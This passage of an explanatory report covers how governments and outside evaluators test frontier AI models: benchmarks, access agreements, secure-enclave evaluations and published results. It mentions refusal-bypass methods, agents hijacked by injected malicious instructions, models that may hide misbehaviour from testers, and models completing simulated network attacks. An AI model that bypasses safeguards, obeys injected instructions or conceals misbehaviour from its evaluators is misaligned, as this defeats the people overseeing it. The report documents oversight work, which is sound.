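Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were generally right about 50% of the time, and the best scored about 67%. With 600 questions, a score of 67% has a margin of error of just under four percentage points, which is far more precise than any result from the laboratory trial. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice can get from a language model. However, the results Scale reported measure how well models answer questions, and don't compare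 people who have a model with people who don't.

FedScoop also doesn't give a human score for comparison. If novices with a search engine could also answer half the questions, a model that scores 50% might save them time but add little to what they can achieve. If they could answer only 5%, the same score would be more worrying. An average accuracy of 50% also means half the answers are wrong, and the laboratory trial suggests that novices have trouble telling which ones.

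DualChem may be more useful as a test of safeguards. Scale found large differences between the models' and experts' judgements of how dangerous each question was. Even when a model recognised a question as dual-use, it usually answered anyway. That may be reasonable, because most people who ask about chemistry have legitimate reasons. More tellingly, Sehwag found no relationship between the models' willingness to answer and the balance of risk and benefit, having expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low.

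All these figures come from Scale, which has a commercial interest in the approach. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, said the company could easily build similar tests in any field the government cares about. This may be harder than he suggests, since the first benchmark arrived 20 months after the partnership was announced. He also said the government must do the analysis and make the policy decisions.

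Researchers could test whether a benchmark like DualChem can stand in for an uplift study. They would have to run trials with several models of different ability and check whether the models with higher scores also helped people more. The 2025 trial can't show this, because its participants could switch freely between models from three companies and the researchers measured the effect of having all of them at once.

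## On what terms do companies let outsiders test their models?

A tester can run a benchmark such as DualChem with little more than an ordinary customer's access to each model. Testing a model before its release, or with its safeguards off, requires the developer's consent or a legal power to demand access. American and British testers rely on consent. The European Commission has had the power to demand access since 2 August 2026.

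Access is easiest when a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers set by training. CAISI needed no agreement to evaluate the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, because anyone can download and run them. With a closed model, an outsider starts with the same access as a customer, sending prompts and getting answers with all the filters on. The developer can go further by supplying a version that refuses less, explaining how the filters work, or opening its internal records. METR believes that testers will need access to internal records, or something close to it, to catch a model that hides its misbehaviour.

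### The American agreements

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI became the first companies to sign testing agreements with the US government. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes both as memorandums of understanding that would give the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements, together with its British counterpart. A memorandum of understanding normally records intentions and is not enforceable in court. These two may go further, but NIST's announcement does not include their wording.

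On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary's instructions. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concludes that every major American developer now takes part, but the five it counts don't include Meta.

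The agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. The later assessments are useful because a developer can change a model's safeguards after release, and users can find new ways around them. Testing can take place in classified settings, often on models with reduced safeguards. The task force of experts from other agencies is called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). The companies can use what CAISI learns to improve their products, and NIST describes these improvements as voluntary.

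NIST's summary omits much of what a reader needs to judge the tests, including how long testers have each model, which models a company must offer, who pays for the computing, and whether the company can delay or block publication. Such terms can change a result. A low token limit, for example, could make a dangerous model look harmless. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

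Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes one of the new agreements. The company and NIST will jointly develop methods, data sets and workflows for adversarial assessments, in which testers try to make a model fail or misbehave. Shared methods should make such tests easier to repeat. But a company that helps design a test also learns what it covers, so CAISI would still need some tests that Microsoft hasn't seen.

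### How a CRADA works

Some of CAISI's other partnerships have a more detailed legal basis, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Congress created CRADAs in 1986, and the rules are in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 3710a*. Both sides can contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, but only the outside party can contribute money, so a federal laboratory can't use a CRADA to pay a company for a benchmark.

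The laboratory can, however, use a company's money to hire people for the joint work, and these people don't count towards the agency's staffing limits. That could appeal to CAISI, which is short of money and experts, but the company would then be paying some of the people who test its models. The law requires agencies to review their rules on conflicts of interest, but it doesn't forbid this arrangement.

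If CAISI and a developer work together on a way to detect hidden backdoors in models, ownership of the method depends on who invented it. If only the developer's employees did, the developer can keep the patent, and the government normally gets a free, permanent licence to use the method. If a CAISI employee invented all or part of it, the developer must have the option of an exclusive licence in a field of use agreed in advance. The government again keeps a free licence, and in exceptional cases, such as an unmet safety need, it can require the developer to license others. A developer could therefore get exclusive commercial rights to a testing method that a government scientist helped to invent, and third-party evaluators might then need the developer's permission to use it.

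Most evaluations produce scores and transcripts, which nobody can patent. For these, the rules on confidentiality matter more:

- The laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that it obtains from the company. This rule has no time limit.
- The joint work may itself produce information that would count as confidential if it had come from the company. The laboratory's director may protect this for up to five years, even against requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency can extend the period to 30 years for information, such as nuclear technology, that may take that long to reach the market.

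A score for an unreleased model could plausibly fall under the second rule. If the director chose to protect it, a journalist who asked for it might have to wait five years, by which time the model would be obsolete. But the rule permits secrecy without requiring it, and the law gives the company no veto over publication, although the two sides could write one into their agreement.

Scale AI's partnership with CAISI, which produced DualChem, is a CRADA, as is membership of NIST's consortium. NIST's *Announcement* describes a third CRADA, with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for secure computation between organisations. All three are mainly about tools and methods. The agreements for testing the leading developers' models seem different. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson describes the renegotiated Anthropic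 and OpenAI partnerships as "updated MOUs" (memorandums of understanding). NIST calls those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI "agreements", a term that doesn't specify their legal form.

The difference between a CRADA and a memorandum matters most for information that CAISI generates itself. The Freedom of Information Act's ordinary exemption for business secrets protects what a company hands over, with or without a CRADA, but it generally doesn't cover an agency's own findings. A company with only a memorandum may therefore have less protection against the release of a bad score, unless the score is classified.

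### Executive Order 14409

The testing agreements cover several kinds of national-security risk. President Trump set up a separate process for hacking alone on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design the process, which has four steps:

1. Agencies build classified benchmarks of advanced cyber capability and set a threshold on them.
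2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is above the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose trusted partners to receive the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

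The order places the 30 days before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports such as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describe them only as a period before release. Partners may get a model much earlier than the public does. Anthropic, for example, announced in April 2026 that selected partners would get its Mythos model, and in June it was still only widening that group. If the order had already applied, the government would have received the model before April.

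Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could take part and offer only a week. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that officials had discussed making government approval mandatory. The final order states that it authorizes no licensing or preclearance requirement. A month is enough for many automated hacking tests, but a study of how much a model helps human hackers could easily take longer. In Hong and colleagues' biology trial, the laboratory sessions alone lasted eight weeks.

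Classifying the benchmarks should keep them out of training data, but it also stops outsiders from checking them for mistakes. OpenAI's reviewers could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because they could read its tasks and tests. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. Liu wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. But they depend on government contracts, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency whose benchmarks they checked.

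The White House had finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models by 3 August and went over it with companies the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them. Only participating companies were to receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

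Outsiders therefore don't know how the framework fits with CAISI's agreements. The order makes the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency responsible for designing the framework, and only requires them to consult NIST's director. A developer might have to give the same model to two groups of government testers, or the groups might share one set of tests. If neither happens, CAISI's experience could be lost.

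*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but significant for the institutions it creates. If Congress later made testing compulsory, it would already have benchmarks and a review process to build on. The Congressional Research Service says the current order could miss a dangerous model if its developer declines to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short.

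### What UK AISI gets by asking

UK AISI can't compel developers to provide models either, but some have shared a lot with it voluntarily. In its account of work with CAISI on Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems, AISI reports that both companies supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards. A tester who knows how a filter works can target its weak points and find more of them in the same time. This brings the test result closer to the worst case, much as strong elicitation brings a capability score closer to a model's limit. But it also overstates how easily an attacker without that knowledge would succeed.

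The British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to test models jointly and to share research and model access, according to AISI's announcement. Joint testing can spare a developer from running two separate projects and lets each institute check the other's results.

Microsoft signed agreements with both institutes in 2026, covering different subjects. The British agreement covers dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and also how conversational AI affects users in sensitive situations. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* lists these subjects but gives no terms. Microsoft promises to share what it learns, which is a weaker commitment than letting AISI publish its own findings. Google DeepMind also has a memorandum of understanding with AISI, which Isaac and Larter of the company say focuses on foundational safety and security research. Such an agreement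 may produce better methods without committing the company to submit its next model for testing.

### What the European Union can demand

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission, through its AI Office, a legal right to test a general-purpose model when the documents it has obtained don't establish whether the developer complies with the law. It can also test models to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

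The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

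The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission's power to evaluate models is clearest after release. CAISI, by contrast, has tested unreleased models. If a developer used a powerful model only inside the company, it might let CAISI examine the model, but the Commission could find it hard to argue that it had the right to do so.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI partly fills this gap. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their highest-risk models, in addition to their own tests, as part of the risk assessment they complete before release. A developer can skip the external evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when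 deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The developer chooses the evaluator, so the Code gives the public less assurance than an evaluation by the AI Office would. Signing the Code is also optional, and Meta declined in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

### Voluntary and compelled access

| | US testing agreements | Executive Order 14409 | UK AISI's agreements | EU AI Act, Article 92 |
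|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | National-security risks | Advanced cyber capability | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards, some effects on users | Compliance and systemic risks |
| Timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | Before and after release | Clearest after release |
| Can the government insist? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Are the terms public? | Summary only | Order yes, framework no | Summary only | Yes |

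Testers who have a developer's consent can usually start sooner than those who rely on legal powers. NIST says CAISI's agreements are flexible enough to allow a quick response to new advances. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for each request and set a deadline, and a developer can challenge a fine in court. If a model's release is two weeks away, a call between engineers who already work together is likely to achieve more than a formal request.

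Depth of access is harder to compare. The Commission's legal right to request source code may go further than any access UK AISI has received. But an official has to know that an internal tool exists before asking for it, whereas a cooperative developer can offer it. Developers may also be more candid with a tester who can't punish them. If an engineer mentions a weak filter to UK AISI, it helps fix the filter, whereas the AI Office might use the same remark as evidence in a case against the company.

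This argument is plausible, but most of the evidence for it comes from UK AISI, CAISI and the companies, all of whom want their partnerships to continue. The Commission has also had its power for too short a time for a fair comparison. Researchers would get better evidence by comparing what each kind of tester received and found when examining the same model.

Compulsory testing has a clearer advantage in coverage. If companies decide which models to submit, the tested models are not a random sample of all models. A developer whose own tests gave alarming results has strong reasons both to get help and to keep outsiders away. If such developers keep outsiders away even occasionally, the published results will make the models in use look safer than they are. A government could correct for this only if it knew which models companies had held back, and a voluntary system doesn't require them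 to say.

The need for consent also gives the developer influence over the tester, because the developer can withdraw access after an unwelcome report. In the United States, the government can also put pressure on the developer. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Tom's Hardware reports that the Pentagon had earlier designated the company a supply-chain risk, after it refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons. A company in that position may not feel free to refuse a test. Anthropic's original testing agreement dates from 2024, before these events, but the pressure may affect how the company sees the current one.

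The two kinds of access can also support each other. A developer has a reason to cooperate voluntarily if it knows the Commission can order an evaluation. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue about a company's internal tests and safeguards before it requests access to the model. American officials can hold the same kind of discussion, but they have no equivalent power to order a test if the company withdraws.

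## How can a test be shared without exposing the questions or the model?

Testers keep questions secret because a developer could train a model on them, even by accident. Developers keep a closed model's weights secret because they are expensive to produce, and because a thief could run a dangerous model without its safeguards. But the questions and the model have to be on the same computer during the test, and whoever controls that computer can usually see both.

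The conflict doesn't arise for models with published weights, such as DeepSeek's. Developers of closed models occasionally give outsiders the weights for other work, such as studying a model's hidden activations. But *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving a leading model's unencrypted weights to keep a benchmark secret.

### The tester runs the model

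NIST has long handled this problem in face recognition by running the software itself. A developer sends NIST a compiled program that meets the agency's specifications, but not the source code. NIST runs the program on photographs the developer never sees, such as visa and arrest photographs, and publishes the error rates under the developer's name. Because NIST also controls the photographs, it can investigate things that developers haven't reported. In 2019, for example, it found that many algorithms made more false matches for some ethnic groups than for others.

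In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which uses the same approach for a wider range of AI models. A data provider gives NIST an unpublished data set and a task, and a model provider submits a model. NIST runs the model on the data, so neither provider sees what the other submitted. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the three opening tests, in which a model receives text and an image and answers in text.

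| Field | Task | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum science | Help to control quantum dots, tiny structures that can hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Genomics | Help to check variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety | Recognise emergencies in images | 3,000 | Detection cost, a weighted penalty for missed events and false alarms |

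Anyone can enter a model that works with the programme's software interface if they accept the evaluation plan and the participation agreement. NIST tests models in order of arrival, as capacity allows, but in the early phases it selects data sets by how easy they are to add and how useful they are likely to be. The public leaderboard gives each model's name, score and uncertainty.

NIST also posts the results of every submitted system and names the organisation behind it. This protects against developers testing many versions and publishing only the best result, which they can do even when the questions are secret. Trask and colleagues cite a developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, and then published the best one. If 27 equally good versions of the model in the GPQA-Diamond example each took that test once, the highest score would on average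 be about three points too high through luck alone. Readers can allow for this if all 27 results are public.

So far AITE has only three tests, none of which measures a dangerous capability, although NIST eventually wants hundreds. It began with results from one open-source model. NIST's *FAQs* warn that a model's results on the current tasks may not carry over to new ones.

Developers of closed frontier models may also hesitate to submit them. NIST promises to protect submissions as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive material that is not classified. But its road map (NIST, 2026) lists security adequate for such data as a goal of the finished programme, so a developer might reasonably ask what protection exists now. A frontier model's weights are also worth far more than most face recognition programs, and NIST would need many expensive processors to run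 the model.

### The company runs the model

Testers more often send their questions through the company's interface, as a customer would. The model's weights stay on the company's servers, but those servers receive every question as readable text. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that "zero-logging protocols" and contracts have long kept outside testers' questions confidential. Under zero logging, the company promises not to record what the tester sends.

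A tester has no easy way to check that promise. Even an honest company could leave a recording system on by mistake and later train a model on the recorded questions. A cautious tester therefore treats a question as partly used up once a company's server has received it. MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks, keeps a reserve of questions for its safety benchmark AILuminate, and no model had processed any of them before a pilot in 2026.

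The interface also lets the company control which tests are possible. For example, if it returns only text, an evaluator can't get the probability that the model assigned to each answer. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a case study on the British government's website, adds that a company can refuse to extend its interface because of the cost.

UK AISI's Inspect is open software for running evaluations. A test in Inspect has a data set of questions, a solver (the prompts, tools and steps that produce an answer) and a scorer that marks the answer. A tester can publish the solver and scorer but keep the data set private. Other laboratories can then repeat the procedure with their own questions, and outsiders can check the scorer for bugs. However, if the tester connects Inspect to the interface of the company whose model is being tested, the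 company still receives the questions as readable text.

### Sending the code to the data

PySyft, free software from OpenMined, lets a researcher run code on data they can't see. In a trial that ended in November 2023, four outside researchers used it to study logs from the recommendation systems of LinkedIn and the video site DailyMotion. They wrote their code on mock data with the same structure as the real logs, and the logs never left the companies' servers. PySyft used differential privacy, which adds random noise so a result reveals very little about any one user. Each company also set a privacy budget, a limit on how much the researchers could learn in total.

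This arrangement protects the company's data but not the researcher's questions. That was acceptable for statistics about recommendations, but a tester with secret questions needs a computer that neither side can look into. A secure enclave comes close. Its chip encrypts everything in memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also uses secret numbers stored in it at the factory to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Before sending anything, each side can check that the fingerprint matches the software it agreed to. This check is called attestation.

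Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a trial that OpenMined ran in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. One request went through these steps:

1. Anthropic put a model on its own server, and UK AISI put biology questions on another. Each added a mock version with the same format but invented content.
2. A researcher wrote the test code using the mock versions. The researcher submitted it with rules on what the code could use, how it could run and who would receive the result.
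3. Both organisations read the code and the rules, and could check the enclave's attestation. They then signed their approval without seeing each other's real material.
4. The two servers sent the model and the questions to the enclave over encrypted connections, and the enclave ran the approved code.
5. The enclave sent the result to the researcher alone, deleted what was left and shut down.

The process took 28 minutes, of which the participants spent just over one minute waiting for the computers. People's work took up most of the time, even with only five questions and everyone on the same call. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) regards the trial as proof that a government body and an AI company can share control of an evaluation. But the model was GPT-2, which anyone could download, and the questions were also public. A company would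 probably take much longer to approve code that accesses its most valuable product.

CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined on 27 March 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two will use PySyft to study evaluations in which the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential. One intended use is measuring how much AI helps people at work, which may require data that employers can't release. The announcement doesn't specify which models or benchmarks they will use.

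In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that it had taken part in the first such test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with questions from MLCommons' reserve. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google could see neither the questions nor the answers. AVERI's staff decrypted and marked the answers themselves, so they could read individual answers as well as a final score.

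Code was harder to protect than data because each side has to approve the other's code, which may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues address this by letting each side black out parts of its code while software checks that the hidden parts use only basic functions from an approved list. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave. Google's model, however, relied on private functions that were too much work to replace for the pilot. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code, and it accepted the test on those terms.

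In theory, the tester has to trust only that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer won't work together to break the encryption, and that the chip and the approved software have no serious flaws. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner. Its services signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders couldn't rebuild every part of the system software to confirm its fingerprint, so the testers still depended heavily on Google's honesty. The enclave gave them better protection against accidents, because a forgotten log file could no longer expose the questions.

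Using a different host would remove some of this dependence. The 2024 trial, for instance, ran on Microsoft's cloud. Whoever sets up the enclave can switch it off but gains no other control over it.

| Arrangement | Who can see the questions | Who has the model | What the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST runs submitted models | Data provider and NIST | Developer and NIST | NIST's security and honesty |
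| Tester uses the company's interface | Tester and company | Company | The company's promise not to keep the questions |
| Both sides use an enclave | Tester | Company | The chip manufacturer, the cloud provider and any code that nobody could inspect |

The pilot ran on a single processor, and the encryption itself slows such a processor by less than 5%. The largest models need many processors, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between processors could reveal something about the model's design. Google, OpenMined and the testers wrote the technical report together. It is evidence that the arrangement can work, but it gives no scores, so it can't show whether Gemini does worse on questions that Google has never seen.

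### The cost of secrecy

Outsiders can't check a hidden test, such as DualChem or one of the government's classified hacking benchmarks, for faulty questions. If the answer key were wrong on 10% of the questions, a model that knew every answer would score about 90%. A reader who saw only the score might conclude that the model had failed the hardest questions, and the developer couldn't prove otherwise.

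Testers can limit what they hide. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that the government should withhold details that could help an attacker but publish its definitions and criteria. The article is about the White House's unpublished testing framework, but its argument also applies to benchmarks. A tester can explain what a test measures and how experts checked the questions without releasing the questions themselves. NIST does part of this for AITE by publishing a plan for each test. Such documents help readers judge whether a test suits its purpose, but readers can't use them to find wrong answers in the key.

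A tester can release a sample of the questions so that outsiders can look for wrong answers. The sample should be random, because a tester who picks the questions may leave out the doubtful ones. The sample will eventually get into training data, but that can be useful, because a later model that does much better on it than on the hidden questions was probably trained on the sample.

A tester can also publish a whole set of questions after replacing it. Outsiders can then check the old scores. If the same people wrote both sets in the same way, the errors in the old set also suggest how many to expect in the new one. However, the tester has to keep paying for new questions and must run some models on both sets so that readers can compare old and new scores.

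Neither remedy suits questions about biological or chemical weapons, because the questions and answers could themselves help an attacker. For these, the tester could have an outside specialist with a security clearance audit the set. The auditor would need to read only a sample. If a test has 600 questions and the auditor finds no faults in a random 60, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the questions are faulty. This assumes that the auditor recognises every fault, which is optimistic for very hard questions. The public would also have to trust the auditor, so it would help if someone other than the tester chose the auditor.

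The tester can make errors easier to find by publishing each model's result on every question, identifying each question by number instead of printing its text. If weak models usually get question 212 right and the strongest models get it wrong, the answer key may contain an error. An outsider who noticed that pattern could ask the auditor to check the question.

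## What have government tests found?

Outsiders rarely see a government tester's results for each question, and often they see no results at all. CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations, but NIST's list of announcements names only a few of the models covered. UK AISI publishes more, but its first public analysis of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, came out in December 2025, two years after the institute began testing. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. In 2025, a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time.

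The British and American institutes published their first joint tests in late 2024. AISI lists reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (19 November) and OpenAI's o1 (18 December). Both institutes had access to the models before release, but the reports came out about four weeks after Anthropic's launch and two weeks after OpenAI's. Both models are now obsolete, but the tests still matter because they showed that two governments could examine the same unreleased model together.

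### Safeguard tests in 2025

In 2025 the institutes also looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, and both companies described the work that September. OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that its engineers fixed them within one business day. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, some of which led to changes in the filters. Anthropic reported that it had patched several weaknesses the institutes found and that one finding led it to redesign part of its safeguards.

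These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can't check how well the repairs worked. But the accounts are specific, and it's unflattering for a company to admit that a government tester found something its own staff had missed.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

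The differences in security were larger. When testers used a common method of bypassing refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. NIST's announcement doesn't include the two underlying rates, so they could be 60% and 5%, or 6% and 0.5%.

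The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report showed that "American AI dominates". The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) highlighted the phrase "adversary AI", which would be unusual in a report on reference materials. Such language gives readers a reason to check which comparisons CAISI chose. For example, NIST based its claim that DeepSeek's models cost more to use on a comparison with one American model, which was 35% cheaper on average.

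In December 2025, CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 93.1% on a mathematics test, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%, but only 40.0% on Cybench, a hacking test on which GPT-5 scored 73.5%. CAISI also measured how often models' answers agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. Kimi K2 Thinking's rate was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, so an English-only test would have missed most of this agreement.

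DeepSeek V4 Pro provides the best case for judging CAISI's method. CAISI (2026) concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own figures put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's scores show where the disagreement comes from:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
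| PortBench (translating programs between languages) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience (scientific reasoning) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Average of three mathematics tests | 96% | 94% | 98% |

V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on the first three tests and is close or slightly ahead on the others. CAISI combined the results using a simple form of item response theory, which assumes that every question separates stronger models from weaker ones equally well. This put V4 Pro at 800 points, Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

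One objection is to CAISI's weighting, which counts each of five fields equally and then each benchmark equally within its field. Of the nine benchmarks, the three on which V4 Pro did worst get half the total weight. Three of the other six are mathematics tests, which together get one fifth of the weight. The published margin of error, 28 points for V4 Pro, accounts for chance but not for the choice of tests.

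The token budget is also open to question. CAISI allowed one million weighted tokens per task on PortBench and the hacking test, and half that on SWE-bench Verified, while some of UK AISI's hacking tasks need tens of millions. All the models had the same limits, but these could disadvantage a model that needs more tokens to finish a task. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, harness and budget. Jiang and colleagues' warning about item response theory applies here too, because CAISI fitted its scale to only 35 models.

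CAISI has good answers to some of these criticisms. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek could choose which benchmarks to report. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty test set-up unlikely. The mathematics tests can't show much of a gap between the models because every model scores above 90%.

The private tests are CAISI's main contribution. PortBench is secret, and the ARC-AGI-2 set is mostly secret. CAISI's scores can't show whether V4 Pro scored lower on these tests because contamination had raised its public scores or because it is worse at the skills they measure.

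How far China lags also depends on what is tested. In July 2026, AISI found V4 Pro comparable on hacking tasks to Claude Opus 4.5, a model five months older. That doesn't contradict CAISI's estimate of eight months, which covers five fields.

CAISI also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the nearest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. An agency that only wanted to promote American models could have left that result out.

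### Claude Mythos Preview and the ten-attempt problem

UK AISI's best-known results come from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes ten attempts by an early version of Anthropic's model, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. The model completed the full attack in three of them, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

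Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges, which test single skills. The ranges are more realistic than these challenges but easier than real targets, because AISI gave the model access to the network, nobody defended the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access. The model was still making progress at 100 million tokens, so AISI expects it would do better with more tokens.

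A month later, AISI tested a newer version, which finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, so the increase from three to six is weak evidence that the rate doubled. An exact interval, which statisticians use for samples this small, excludes a success rate only if that rate would produce a count at least as high as the one observed, or at least as low, less than 2.5% of the time.

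| Version | Finished attempts | Exact 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Early Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Later Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The two intervals overlap from 26% to 65%. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two versions are equally good, so testing the difference directly is better. If the versions were equally good and together finished nine of 20 attempts, a split at least as uneven as six and three would happen 37% of the time. AISI would need about 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60%, according to the formula for the size of uplift trials.

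The evidence for a real improvement comes from AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Neither the early version nor any other model had completed it, but the later version did so in 3 of 10 attempts. This sample is also small. If the early version had ten attempts, its failures would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 31%. But the later version also did better on the first range, and chance is unlikely to explain both results together.

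AISI separately measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, using many more tasks. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for this length fell from eight months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded even the faster trend. It was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to finish one of AISI's ranges.

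### The joint test of Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026 the two institutes published a joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a month after White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI (2026) calls the results preliminary because the way Moonshot AI hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run.

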